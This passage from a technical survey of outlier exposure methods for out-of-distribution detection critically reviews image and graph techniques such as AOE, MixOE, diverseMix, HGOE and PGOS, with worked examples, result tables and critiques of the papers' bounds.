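The results for YFCC-15M fit this explanation. Its photographs helped a CIFAR-10 network detect images from other datasets but not unseen classes, many of which came from CIFAR itself and so had the same style as the ID data. The 300K Random Images dataset helped with both. Its images come from the same collection as CIFAR-10, so the network can't rely much on style to separate them and has to rely more on content. The random images may also include some of the classes meant to be unseen, which would make the test easier.

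PSA's benchmark tests for shortcuts by dividing the test images into ID and OOD by what they show. A picture of a known class counts as ID even if it comes from another dataset, so a detector that recognises datasets instead of content does badly. OE's AUROC on this benchmark was 88.9%, compared with 92.9% for ordinary training without outliers. Contaminated training outliers probably contributed to the lower score, so the result doesn't measure the effect of shortcuts alone.

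PSA weakens the shortcut by adding some Tiny ImageNet images to the ID data. Because images from this auxiliary dataset then appear in both the ID data and the outliers, a network can no longer separate the two just by recognising which dataset an image came from. Mixing ID and external data within a single example also makes the source dataset less informative.

### Whether uniform labels are the right target

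Wan and colleagues, like Lei and colleagues, object to training the network to treat an outlier as equally likely to belong to every class. They give the example of a classifier of cats, dogs and trucks that is trained with a school bus as an outlier. A school bus resembles a truck much more than a cat, and they argue that a uniform label discards this similarity and makes detection worse.

Their method, AOE, uses a softened copy of the network's prediction as the label. It divides the logits by a temperature $T > 1$ before turning them into probabilities. If the network gives the school bus logits of 2 for truck and 0 for cat and dog, the prediction is (0.79, 0.11, 0.11). With $T = 2$, the label becomes (0.58, 0.21, 0.21), which still gives truck the highest probability. The method learns $T$ during training, and the value usually settled between 1.5 and 2.

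One of their theorems compares the effect of the two labels after a single training step. With learning rate $\eta$, the gap between the two largest logits shrinks by

$$\eta\,\big[(p_a - p_b) - (q_a - q_b)\big]$$

where $p$ is the prediction, $q$ is the label, and $a$ and $b$ are the two top classes. For the school bus, the gap shrinks by $0.68\eta$ with a uniform label and $0.32\eta$ with the softened one. The softened label therefore preserves more of the relation to trucks. But it is always flatter than the current prediction, so repeated steps still push towards a uniform prediction, only more gently.

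A gentler push doesn't necessarily improve detection. To argue that it does, Wan and colleagues derive an upper bound on the separation $\Delta$, which is the average top-class probability on ID data minus the average on outliers:

$$\Delta \le \frac{1}{1+e^{-\mu_{\text{in}}}} - g(\mu_{\text{out}}) - \tfrac12\, g'(\mu_{\text{out}})\,v^2 + R, \qquad g(t) = \frac{1}{1+(K-1)e^{-t}}$$

Here $\mu_{\text{in}}$ and $\mu_{\text{out}}$ are the average gaps between the two largest logits on ID data and on outliers, $v^2$ is the variance of the gap on outliers, and $R$ is a remainder that they don't bound. They interpret the variance term as a penalty for flattening the predictions too much.

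The formula doesn't seem to support that reading. With ten classes, $\mu_{\text{in}} = 6$, $v = 1$ and the remainder left out, the bound is 0.42 when $\mu_{\text{out}}$ is 2 and 0.85 when it is 0, so more flattening allows more separation. An upper bound also can't show that the actual separation is small. The theorem leaves out any harm that flattening does to the features the network uses for ID data, which seems a more plausible reason for uniform labels to hurt.

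The case for AOE therefore rests mainly on its experiments. The table gives FPR95 for the version that learns the temperature and the network together:

| ID data | Test outliers | OE | AOE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near-OOD | 19.8% | 17.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Far-OOD | 13.1% | 10.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Near-OOD | 30.7% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Far-OOD | 54.8% | 46.1% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Near-OOD | 52.6% | 50.8% |
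| ImageNet, 200 classes | Far-OOD | 35.2% | 33.1% |

AOE did better in every row, but most of the gains are small, and the largest depends on the network. On far-OOD data for CIFAR-100, AOE reduced FPR95 by 8.7 percentage points with ResNet-18 but only 1.3 points with a Wide ResNet. Random soft labels, which contain no information about related classes, gave about half of the ResNet-18 gain. But on CIFAR-10 they did slightly worse than OE on far-OOD data, so the relation to known classes may still matter.

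Wan and colleagues say that AOE has little advantage when the outliers are unlike any ID class, because the softened labels are then nearly uniform anyway. Better labels also don't make up for unsuitable outliers. LogitNorm, which trains without outliers, had an FPR95 of 25.3% on far-OOD data for the 200 ImageNet classes, compared with 33.1% for AOE.

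## Why one kind can leave gaps, and mixing the two to fill them

A detector has to extrapolate wherever its training included neither ID data nor outliers. Internal outliers usually lie close to the ID data and external ones usually lie further away, so training with only one kind leaves a region uncovered. Training with both might cover both regions.

The argument concerns location, so it supports combining sources only as far as internal outliers really do land nearby and external ones far away.

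### Uncertainty near the data may not spread outwards

An early method by Kimin Lee and colleagues uses an image generator to produce outliers at the low-density edge of the ID data, and trains a "confident classifier" to give them uniform predictions. The method relies on the classifier then being uncertain about everything further from the ID data too. In *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019) argue that the uncertainty usually won't extend that far.

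The argument is about ReLU networks, a common type that divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes each logit as a linear function within a region. A straight line away from the data eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there, every logit changes at a constant rate, so the probability of the class with the fastest-growing logit approaches 1. The only exception is an exact tie for the fastest growth, which training does not enforce.

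Suppose a two-class network gives each class a probability of 50% at a training outlier, and the gap between the logits grows by 0.2 per unit of distance beyond it. The network is then 88% confident after 10 units and 98% confident after 20. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to images, because pixel values have a limited range, but a network can still become confident at a finite distance.

To test this, Vernekar and colleagues drew two classes of points from Gaussians centred at (−10, 0) and (10, 0), with variance 1 in each direction. The training outliers lay close around the two clusters, and the test outliers came from a square extending from −50 to 50 in both directions. The confident classifier gave highly confident predictions for many of the distant points. The problem was milder but still there with sigmoid units, whose output is bounded.

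They then added an "unknown" class, and the classifier assigned the distant points to it. The reason may be that trends in the logits continue beyond the training outliers. Suppose that at the edge of a cluster, the correct class's logit is 4 higher than the other known class's. With uniform labels, this lead should fall to 0 at an outlier one unit further out. If the trend continues for another unit, the lead is −4, and the network is 98% confident in the wrong class. With an "unknown" class, the correct class might go from leading "unknown" by 4 at the edge to trailing it by 4 at the outlier. Continuing that trend raises the network's confidence that the input is unknown.

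Vernekar and colleagues acknowledge that training is not guaranteed to find this solution. The solution also depends on outliers surrounding the data. When they trained Lee's generator on their two clusters, its outliers covered only part of the boundary, which may be why Lee and colleagues had found an extra class less effective. Both kinds of classifier worked when the training outliers came from the whole square, so the choice between uniform labels and an extra class may matter mainly when the outliers stay close to the ID data.

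### Distant outliers leave the nearby region open

Now suppose the ID data again fill two stretches of the number line, from −5 to −3 and from 3 to 5, but all the training outliers lie below −20 or above 20. A detector that accepts only the two stretches makes no training errors, but neither does one that accepts everything between −12 and 12. The second detector would wrongly accept an input at 0, between the stretches, and another at 8, outside them. The training outliers provide no reason to prefer the first detector.

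Photographs show a similar pattern. In *Mixture Outlier Exposure*, Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers of aircraft, cars, butterflies and birds, and held out some classes of each as near-OOD data. The bird classifier was trained on 200 species, with 55 others held out. For each classifier, images from the other three datasets served as far-OOD data. The external outliers were web photographs, from which they removed 491,000 images related to any of the four subjects.

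In the bird experiment, with the threshold set to accept 95% of ID images, ordinary OE raised the share of far-OOD images detected from 69% to 98%, but the share of unseen-species images detected fell from 22% to 21%. On the other three datasets, OE also improved detection of far-OOD images and slightly hurt detection of unseen classes.

Mining hard outliers, as ATOM does, lowered detection of unseen classes by 3.1 percentage points for aircraft, 4.9 for cars and 2.3 for birds. Mining can only find nearby outliers that the collection contains, and this collection no longer contained the most relevant images.

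In a two-dimensional view of the network's features, the external outliers surrounded the far-OOD images but missed much of the wider area where the unseen classes fell. Better coverage would solve only part of the problem, because some unseen classes lay inside ID clusters, and no boundary can separate those inputs until the network's features change.

### Could a close boundary make distant outliers redundant?

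If nearby outliers completely enclose the ID data and the classifier labels everything beyond them "unknown", training on distant outliers as well adds nothing. This is a serious objection to combining the two kinds, and the experiment with two clusters supports it.

So do the results of Vernekar and colleagues with the generated outliers described earlier, which lie just off the data manifold or near the edge of the data on it. They trained with these outliers and an extra class, but no distant outliers. For Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small grey pictures of clothing, FPR95 was 0.0% on Gaussian noise, 0.2% on uniform noise, and 0.6% on random points on a sphere around the origin, at the distance of the furthest ID image. The confident classifier's FPR95 on the same inputs was 32.2%, 71.0% and 99.3%. It used different outliers and different labels, so the comparison doesn't show which difference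 mattered more.

Enclosing larger and more varied images is probably harder. A few outliers per image were enough for small grey pictures, but Vernekar and colleagues hadn't tried colour photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues also found some contrary evidence, as giving hard outliers more weight slightly worsened detection of noise.

An experiment could settle the question for a given dataset by training the same network on nearby outliers, on distant outliers and on both, with the same total number each time. Each version would need testing on near-OOD data and on far-OOD data that differ from the distant training outliers. If adding distant outliers to nearby ones didn't improve far-OOD detection, the distant ones would be redundant. The result could depend on how the outliers are labeled, so the experiment should try both uniform labels and an extra class. Ablations on graphs and text cover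 part of this comparison.

### Mixing an ID image with an external one

Instead of adding two sets of outliers together, one can make a third kind from an ID input and an external one. Zhang and colleagues do this in MixOE, short for mixture outlier exposure. For an ID image $x_{\text{in}}$ with label $y_{\text{in}}$ and an external image $x_{\text{out}}$, the linear version computes

$$\tilde x = \lambda x_{\text{in}} + (1-\lambda)x_{\text{out}}, \qquad \tilde y = \lambda y_{\text{in}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal U$$

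where $\mathcal U$ is the uniform distribution over the $K$ classes. The cut version pastes a piece of one image into the other, and $\lambda$ is the ID image's share of the result. Each training step draws a new $\lambda$ from a $\text{Beta}(\alpha,\alpha)$ distribution, so the mixtures range from almost entirely ID to almost entirely external.

Suppose a four-class training set includes a mixture of 70% ID image and 30% external image. A pixel with brightness 200 in the ID image and 100 in the external image has brightness 170 in the mixture. The label is $0.7 + 0.3/4 = 0.775$ for the correct class and $0.3/4 = 0.075$ for each other class. If the network predicts (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01), with the correct class first, the gradient on that class's logit is $0.97 - 0.775 = 0.195$, compared with 0.72 if the image had a uniform label. If the network gives the correct class a probability of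 only 0.55, the gradient is −0.225, and training raises that probability.

The label has the same form as the output of an ideal OE classifier, with $\lambda$ in place of $q$. But $\lambda$ is a share of pixels and $q$ is a probability, so the method assumes that confidence should fall in proportion to the pixels replaced. Under this assumption, a mixture very close to an ID image gets nearly the ID label, which makes it much less harmful than a false outlier with a uniform label.

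Mixing also weakens dataset shortcuts, but a network might still learn to detect the blending, which would help little with ordinary photographs.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned already-trained classifiers for ten epochs. The table gives the percentage-point change in the share of OOD images detected, compared with using the top-class probability of a classifier trained without outliers. Each figure is an average over three choices of held-out classes.

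| ID data | OE, far-OOD | OE, unseen classes | MixOE (cut), far-OOD | MixOE (cut), unseen classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | +27.6 | −1.3 | +28.0 | +8.0 |
| Cars | +12.5 | −3.6 | +12.5 | +12.8 |
| Butterflies | +4.9 | −1.8 | +5.4 | +7.4 |
| Birds | +29.3 | −1.0 | +23.2 | +4.3 |

The linear version raised detection of unseen classes by 4.3 to 6.9 points, although it did worse than the baseline on one of the three aircraft splits. Classification accuracy also rose by about one point with either version. But even with MixOE, the bird classifier still accepted about 73% of images of unseen species.

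Some of the gain comes from mixing itself. When Zhang and colleagues mixed pairs of ID images and their labels, detection of unseen classes improved, though less than with MixOE, and far-OOD detection rarely improved. External images therefore also seem to help with both kinds of test.

Simply adding the ID mixtures to ordinary OE lowered accuracy by up to 10%, and detection could be 10 points worse than the baseline on far-OOD images and 20 points worse on unseen classes. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to some ID mixtures and external images having similar features but conflicting labels. The result shows that two sets of training examples can interfere with each other, but it doesn't test combining internal and external outliers, because the ID mixtures had labels split between two known classes instead of outlier labels.

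MixOE's advantage hasn't carried over to standard benchmarks. Yao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)*, measured its FPR95 at 14.5% on CIFAR-10 and 27.7% on CIFAR-100, compared with 9.7% and 19.5% for OE. With 200 ImageNet classes as the ID data, MixOE did better than OE on far-OOD images (50.5% against 55.0%) but worse on near-OOD images (68.4% against 59.1%). The coverage argument predicts the reverse if external outliers are distant. But the external outliers in this test were the other 800 ImageNet classes, which may already have covered the nearby region, leaving little for mixing to add.

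### Mixing logits

Shinohara, Fukuda and Aizawa (2025), in *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection*, mix the network's outputs for the two images instead of the images themselves. The mixed logits are

$$\tilde f = \lambda f(x_{\text{in}}) + (1-\lambda) f(x_{\text{out}})$$

and the target is the same soft label as in MixOE. They also add a consistency loss, $\lVert \tilde f - f(\tilde x)\rVert_2$, which pulls the network's logits for a mixed image towards the mixture of the two separate sets of logits.

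They tested both ideas on three of the datasets from the MixOE experiments. With $\alpha = 1$, FPR95 was:

| Method | Birds | Aircraft | Butterflies |
|---|---|---|---|
| MixOE | 3.5% | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| Logit mixing | 12.8% | 5.9% | 3.5% |
| MixOE with consistency loss | 0.4% | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| Logit mixing with consistency loss | 0.8% | 0.0% | 1.0% |

Logit mixing alone did worse than MixOE on all three datasets, and the consistency loss brought most of the improvement. The coverage argument probably explains this. Logit mixing runs only the original ID and external images through the network, so it provides no training inputs in the region between them. The consistency loss adds such inputs because computing it requires running the mixed image through the network.

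Improving detection sometimes reduced accuracy. For birds, adding the consistency loss to MixOE lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 79.6%. Shinohara and colleagues suggest that the loss shrinks the logits and makes the in-distribution classes harder to tell apart.

Their error rates are far below those of Zhang and colleagues, whose version of MixOE accepted about 73% of unseen birds, compared with 3.5% in this test. The difference is so large that the two tests were almost certainly not the same, so these results are only useful for comparing the four methods with each other.

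### A bound on the error from missing outliers

Yao and colleagues give the coverage argument a formal version. They treat detection as a choice between ID and OOD and bound the test error of a detector $h$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{Err}(h) \le \hat\epsilon(h,f) + \epsilon(h,h^*_{\text{aux}}) + \sup_{h'\in\mathcal H^*_{\text{aux}}}\epsilon_{\text{test}}(h',h^*_{\text{ood}}) + \mathcal R_m(\mathcal H) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2M}} + \beta$$

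The terms are:

- $\hat\epsilon(h,f)$ is the error on the $M$ training examples, where $f$ gives the correct answers.
- $\epsilon(h,h^*_{\text{aux}})$ measures how much $h$ disagrees with an ideal detector for the training distribution. Disagreements count more where the training and test densities differ more.
- The third term is the distribution shift error. $\mathcal H^*_{\text{aux}}$ contains every detector that is ideal for the training distribution, and $h^*_{\text{ood}}$ is ideal for the test distribution. The term is the largest possible disagreement between them on test data.
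- $\mathcal R_m(\mathcal H)$ is the Rademacher complexity of the family of detectors $\mathcal H$, which measures how easily the family can fit random labels.
- The square root allows for an unlucky training sample.
- $\beta$ is four times the lowest test error that any detector in the family can reach.

The choice of outliers matters because it affects the third term. On the number line, with outliers only beyond −20 and 20, a detector that accepts everything from −12 to 12 is ideal for the training distribution. Adding outliers at −8 and 8 rules out that detector, and the worst remaining ideal detector makes fewer mistakes. But a detector that accepts everything from −7 to 7 is still ideal, and it accepts points in the gap at 0.

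The result holds because every detector that is ideal with the larger outlier set is also ideal with the smaller one. Adding outliers can therefore only remove candidates, so the largest disagreement can't grow. Yao and colleagues derive this nesting from two conditions: all training outliers must be truly OOD, and the family must contain a detector that is ideal on both those outliers and all other OOD inputs. They also define the OOD region as everything outside the ID region, so the two regions can't overlap.

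The result extends to mixed outliers under a second assumption, that a sufficiently even mixture of two outliers from different classes belongs to neither class. Yao and colleagues conclude that mixing adds new kinds of outliers and therefore can't raise the bound. But the assumption doesn't ensure that a mixture stays OOD. On the number line, 60% of 20 plus 40% of −20 is 4, which is in the middle of an ID stretch. An average of two unrelated photographs is much less likely to look like a valid ID photograph, though the proof doesn't establish that. A lower upper bound also doesn't guarantee a lower error.

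### Mixing external outliers with each other

The method that goes with the bound, diverseMix, contains no ID data in its mixtures. It increases the variety within an external set as follows:

1. Draw a batch of ID images and a batch of external outliers.
2. Compute the current network's familiarity score $S$ for each outlier, and pair the outliers at random.
3. For a pair $i$ and $j$, turn the scores into weights $s_i = e^{S_i/T}/(e^{S_i/T}+e^{S_j/T})$ and $s_j = 1-s_i$, where $T$ is a temperature.
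4. Draw $\lambda$ from $\text{Beta}(\alpha s_i, \alpha s_j)$ and form the outlier $\lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j$.
5. Train on the ID images and the mixtures with an ordinary outlier loss.

The average value of $\lambda$ is $s_i$, so the outlier that the network scores as more familiar usually contributes more. With $T = 10$ and scores of 12 and 2, the higher-scoring outlier contributes 73% on average. The method therefore concentrates on hard outliers, as mining does, but makes new images from them.

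The clearest test used the same loss with different ways of mixing. Average FPR95 over six test sets was:

| Training outliers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Unmixed | 5.4% | 16.3% |
| Mixed, ignoring scores | 4.0% | 12.6% |
| diverseMix | 1.9% | 8.5% |

Plain mixing accounts for slightly less than half of the improvement. The rest comes from adjusting the mixing weights to the network, which the theorem doesn't cover. With 200 ImageNet classes, diverseMix lowered FPR95 on far-OOD images from OE's 55.0% to 48.6%, but it was slightly worse on near-OOD images, at 59.8% compared with OE's 59.1%. This fits the coverage argument, since mixtures of external images aren't especially likely to fall near the ID data.

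Yao and colleagues also varied the outlier set. Using fewer images from all 1,000 classes made little difference, but using fewer classes with the number of images held fixed clearly hurt every method. Hendrycks and colleagues had seen the same pattern with CIFAR-100 outliers.

### Placing new objects in ID scenes

A mixture can also keep most of an ID image and replace one object. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues, 2026) does this for object detectors, which draw a box around each object and name its class. These detectors learn to treat objects outside their classes as background, so they may output nothing for a sofa on the road.

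Ilyas and colleagues asked ChatGPT for objects that would be unusual in a street scene and got 90 categories, such as penguins and sofas. They then used Stable Diffusion to paint these objects into street photographs, either over a known object or on empty road. They checked the results with Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects from a text description. If it found the new object, they used Grounding DINO's box as the label. If Stable Diffusion had painted another car over a car, they restored the original image and label. If Grounding DINO found nothing, they discarded the box. The final set had 10,702 images, and 16% of the labelled objects were outliers. They fine-tuned several detectors on this set with an extra class.

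They graded the detectors by average precision, which rewards finding objects with accurate boxes and few false alarms. The best score on each of three sets of real road hazards was 57.6%, 29.4% and 39.2%, compared with 48.5%, 22.7% and 22.7% for the strongest earlier method. With one of the smaller detectors, they also studied which properties of the outliers mattered:

| Training outliers | Road obstacles | Unusual road scenes | Small lost objects | Known classes |
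|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0% | 2.4% | 5.2% | 40.4% |
| A quarter of the outliers | 46.4% | 26.1% | 29.9% | 40.0% |
| All outliers | 48.7% | 26.0% | 32.2% | 38.7% |

Using a quarter of the outliers gave most of the benefit and barely reduced performance on known classes. The choice of categories also mattered little. Removing the 20 of 90 categories that also occurred in the test sets lowered the three hazard scores by at most 1.5 points, while removing 20 that didn't occur there lowered them by at most 0.5 points. For a detector that also uses text, removing the unrelated categories hurt slightly more than removing the overlapping ones, which suggests that variety matters more than similarity to the test objects.

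The corrected box labels mattered most. Without them, average precision on road obstacles was 1.3% instead of 46.9%. Part of this drop is specific to object detection, because a detected object doesn't count as correct if its box fits badly.

Mislabelled content is a more general problem. Of 9,952 cars that the generator was supposed to replace, 1,307 were still cars afterwards, and restoring them raised average precision for cars from 51.0% to 54.7%. The detector also got worse when Ilyas and colleagues left 2,741 painted objects unlabelled. It learned to treat them as background, and its score on unusual road scenes fell from 26.0% to 20.0%.

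## Training on both kinds for graphs

HGOE (hybrid external and internal graph outlier exposure) trains one detector on both kinds of outliers. He and colleagues also trained the detector on each kind alone, so their experiments directly test whether the two kinds complement each other.

Each input is a whole graph, such as a molecule or a network of actors who worked together. HGOE adds outliers to the training of an existing detector, *GOOD-D* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2022), which trains without class labels. GOOD-D compares descriptions of the same graph at three levels (single nodes, the whole graph and groups of similar graphs) and gives a high outlier score when they don't match.

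Each test pairs two graph datasets. In Tox21/SIDER, for example, the detector trains on molecules from Tox21, a collection of toxicity tests, and has to flag molecules from SIDER, a collection of drugs with known side effects. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (Cai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) points out that node features, connections and the mix of classes can all change at once between two such datasets. Some pairs of datasets may also overlap, since the same drug can appear in both, which would lower the best possible AUROC.

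### Whether outliers lie between the subgroups

HGOE's premise is that OOD graphs can lie between subgroups of a class. The supporting example, that benzene is liquid and phenol is solid, shows that a small change to a graph can change a molecule's properties. It doesn't show that phenol lies between two ID subgroups, because it includes only one ID molecule.

Phenol can also lie between two ID graphs. Suppose the ID class is molecules that are liquid at room temperature. Replacing a second hydrogen atom, this time with a methyl group, turns phenol into m-cresol, which is liquid. Phenol is then an OOD graph one step away from both benzene and m-cresol, which are ID. Toluene, which is benzene with only the methyl group, is also one step away from each, but it is liquid and therefore ID.

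Phenol and toluene have the same connection pattern. Molecular graphs usually leave out hydrogen, so both are a ring of six nodes with a seventh attached. The seventh node is oxygen in phenol and carbon in toluene, and the two graphs differ only in this node's feature. A method that mixes connection patterns can't control which of the two molecules it produces.

The benchmarks don't test the premise directly either. A graph counts as OOD in them because it comes from another dataset, which need not fall between subgroups of the ID dataset. HGOE could therefore work on these benchmarks even if the premise were wrong. The premise could also be right for some property that the benchmarks don't cover.

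### How HGOE builds an internal outlier

HGOE describes the structure of each subgroup with a graphon, which can be approximated by a matrix of edge probabilities. The entry in row 2 and column 5 is the probability of an edge between the nodes in positions 2 and 5. A simple way to estimate the matrix is to sort the nodes of every graph by their number of neighbours, so that positions are comparable, and then average the graphs' adjacency matrices. If two of three graphs have an edge between positions 2 and 5, the entry is 0.67.

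He and colleagues make an internal outlier as follows:

1. Turn each ID graph into a feature vector and cluster the vectors into three subgroups.
2. Estimate a graphon for each subgroup.
3. Choose two subgroups and take a weighted average of their graphons.
4. Draw a graph size, then draw each edge at random with the probability in the mixed graphon.
5. Copy node features from external graphs.

Consider graphs with four nodes, two in each of two blocks. There are two possible edges inside the blocks and four between them. In subgroup A, nodes mostly connect within their block, and in subgroup B they mostly connect across blocks:

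| Graphon | Edge probability within a block | Edge probability between blocks | Expected edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.2 |
| Subgroup B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 3.8 |
| Equal mixture | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 |

The most common graph in subgroup A is two separate edges, and in subgroup B it is a square. Each makes up about 53% of its subgroup. The mixture has an intermediate number of edges, but neither pattern stands out because all 64 possible graphs on four nodes are equally likely.

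Six of those 64 graphs are either two separate edges or a square. About 9% of the outliers thus have the same structure as the most common graph of one subgroup, so they are false outliers unless their node features distinguish them. With a mixture of 90% A and 10% B, about 30% of draws are two separate edges.

Exact matches become very rare in larger graphs, where the more likely problem is that the outliers are too strange. Graphons are best suited to dense graphs, but molecules are sparse. A molecule with ten atoms and ten bonds uses 22% of the 45 possible pairs. Applying the same probability to 20 atoms produces about 42 bonds, roughly twice as many as in a real molecule of that size. Random placement causes problems even when the number of bonds is right. If 20 bonds are placed at random among 20 atoms, about two atoms on average have no bond, whereas the atoms of a real molecule are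 all connected.

The copied node features can make this worse. An oxygen atom normally forms two bonds, but the steps above don't prevent a copied oxygen atom from having five. A network could then reduce its training loss by detecting impossible chemistry, a dataset shortcut that would do little to help it detect real molecules from another dataset.

HGOE's internal outliers are also only partly internal, because their connections come from the ID data but their node features come from elsewhere. Averaging two subgroups' graphons gives edge probabilities between those of the subgroups, but the resulting graph, with its added features, may lie far from both.

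### The same mixture with the opposite label

*Graph Out-of-Distribution Detection via Test-Time Calibration with Dual Dynamic Dictionaries*, by Hou, Liu and colleagues, also mixes graphons, but it treats mixtures of ID graphs as ID. Its method, BaCa, adjusts a trained detector's scores while the detector is in use. BaCa uses the initial scores to split incoming graphs into probably ID and probably OOD groups, mixes graphons within each group, and samples new graphs from the mixtures as references. A test graph's adjusted score depends partly on whether it resembles the ID or the OOD references.

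The argument for keeping the ID label is a bound on how much mixing can change a structural pattern such as a triangle. Write $t(F,W)$ for the density of pattern $F$ in graphon $W$, which is the probability that randomly chosen positions contain all its edges. If $W_s = \lambda W_G + (1-\lambda)W_H$, the theorem gives

$$|t(F,W_s) - t(F,W_G)| \le (1-\lambda)\,\lVert W_G - W_H\rVert_\square$$

for a pattern typical of $W_G$, where the last factor is the cut norm, a measure of the distance between two graphons.

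The printed bound seems to lack a factor for the number of edges in the pattern. Suppose every edge has probability 1 in one graphon and 0.8 in the other. In an equal mixture, every edge has probability 0.9, so the triangle density falls from 1 in the first graphon to 0.729 in the mixture, a change of 0.271. The printed bound allows a change of only 0.1. Multiplying it by three, the number of edges in a triangle, gives a bound of 0.3, which is large enough.

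Even with this correction, the bound is informative only when the two graphons are similar. That may explain how both methods can work. If two subgroups have similar structures, a mixture of them probably still looks like ID data, and HGOE would train on false outliers. If the subgroups are very different, the mixture may resemble neither, and BaCa would use bad references. Whether a mixture counts as ID therefore depends on the distance between the subgroups and on what the application treats as ID.

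The results don't show which label is better. Hou and colleagues report an average AUROC gain of 8.37% for BaCa over GOODAT, another test-time method, across ten dataset pairs. But BaCa also learns how to compare graphs with its references, and it uses mixtures of probable OOD graphs too. A direct test would train one detector on mixtures labelled as outliers and another on the same mixtures labelled as ID.

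Hou and colleagues also object to external outliers, on the grounds that graph detection normally assumes access to ID data only. The objection is fair when HGOE is compared with methods that use no extra data, but it matters less to someone who has other graph datasets and wants the best detector.

### Weighting the outliers

Some outliers are false and others are too easy, so HGOE uses a boundary-aware loss that is meant to give informative outliers more weight and poor ones less. Because the weights depend on the detector's own score, the loss can't distinguish a hard outlier from an ID graph hidden among the outliers, as with external images.

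The formula for this loss has two branches, and the first applies when the logarithm of a sigmoid exceeds a positive threshold. A sigmoid is always between 0 and 1, so its logarithm is always negative. For example, the logarithm is −0.13 for a raw score of 2 and −2.13 for a raw score of −2. The first branch therefore seems unreachable as the formula is printed in the preprint.

The most likely explanation is a missing minus sign. With the sign restored, the two values would be 0.13 and 2.13, and a threshold of 1, for instance, would separate an outlier the detector already recognises from one it doesn't. If the experiments used the printed formula, every outlier would have gone through the second branch, so the results couldn't be evidence for switching between branches.

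### What each kind contributed

The ablation compares GOOD-D without outliers, with each kind alone and with both. The AUROCs on two dataset pairs were:

| Training outliers | ENZYMES/PROTEIN | Tox21/SIDER |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.15% | 64.98% |
| External only | 62.17% | 66.66% |
| Internal only | 62.12% | 65.49% |
| Both | 64.44% | 68.24% |

(One sentence in the paper's discussion swaps the labels of the two single-source versions. The figures here follow its table.)

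On both dataset pairs, the combined gain is larger than the sum of the separate gains. On ENZYMES/PROTEIN, which consists of protein graphs, the two kinds of outliers add 2.0 points each and 4.3 together. On Tox21/SIDER, internal and external outliers add 1.7 and 0.5 points alone and 3.3 together. This fits the argument that each kind covers a region the other does not, since the combined gain would be expected to be less than the sum if the detector learned the same thing from both.

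On two other dataset pairs, both molecular, adding internal outliers to external ones brought no benefit and possibly a small loss. On FreeSolv/ToxCast, external outliers alone reached 83.36%, compared with 82.89% for both kinds. On ClinTox/LIPO, the figures were 70.78% and 70.09%.

The actor networks in IMDB-M/IMDB-B show a different pattern. External outliers alone lowered AUROC slightly, from 79.10% to 78.56%, while both kinds together raised it to 81.74%. Internal outliers may be more useful here because random edges are less obvious in actor networks than in molecules. Almost any two actors can work together, while atoms have strict limits on their bonds. This explanation would need to be tested on more social networks.

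All these differences are small, and the error bars overlap. The datasets are also small. FreeSolv has 642 molecules, so a test on a tenth of them would use about 64 ID graphs. With 64 OOD graphs as well, a detector whose true AUROC is 80% would have a standard error of about four percentage points. If the versions share the same test graphs, the differences between them are more reliable than this standard error suggests, but a gap of half a point is still very weak evidence that one version is better.

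The ablation also can't isolate the effect of internal outliers, because even the "internal only" version uses node features copied from external graphs. Its gain could come from the mixed structures, the external features or the mismatch between them. Training on mixed structures with node features from ID graphs, or on ID structures with external node features, would separate these possibilities.

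External outliers did at least as well as internal ones on both pairs in the table. In experiments on text, internal outliers did better, so the ranking probably depends on how well a method can imitate plausible inputs of each type.

### Placing internal outliers with a learned policy

*Learning to Explore* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses no external graphs. Its method, PGOS (policy-guided outlier synthesis), trains a program to search the space of feature vectors for gaps between ID clusters, then decodes the points it finds into graphs. PGOS also builds on GOOD-D and adopts HGOE's way of training on outliers.

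The search needs clear clusters, so PGOS first trains an encoder that turns each graph into a feature vector, along with a set of prototypes that act as cluster centres. Training pulls similar graphs towards the same prototype and pushes the prototypes apart. A decoder learns to rebuild each graph's connections and node features from that vector. Because the decoder, not another dataset, supplies the outliers' node features, the outliers are internal in a stricter sense than HGOE's.

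A reinforcement learning agent then moves through the feature space in small steps, starting from the midpoint between two randomly chosen prototypes. Reinforcement learning trains the agent to choose moves that lead to high total reward. For a cluster $i$ with radius $r_i$ and safety margin $\delta_i$, a point at distance $d_i$ from the centre receives

$$R_i = -\left(1-\frac{d_i-r_i}{\delta_i}\right)^2 \quad\text{if } d_i < r_i+\delta_i, \qquad R_i = 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

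and the total reward is the sum over all clusters. The radius is the distance from the centre to the furthest ID point in the cluster.

In the earlier example, the ID data run from −5 to −3 and from 3 to 5, so the centres are −4 and 4 and both radii are 1. We set the margins to 2.

| Position | Where it is | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Middle of the gap | 0 |
| 2 | In the gap, near a cluster | −0.25 |
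| 3 | Inner edge of a cluster | −1 |
| 4 | Centre of a cluster | −2.25 |

PGOS also confines the agent to the smallest sphere around the overall mean that contains all the ID training data. In the example, the sphere runs from −5 to 5, and a move to 8 would put the agent back at 5, where the reward is −1. The only places without a penalty are between −1 and 1, so a well-trained agent stays in the gap. VOS, by contrast, would put about half of its outliers on the outer edges. In many dimensions, the sphere contains a lot of space that isn't between any two clusters, so PGOS won't confine outliers to the gaps as neatly.

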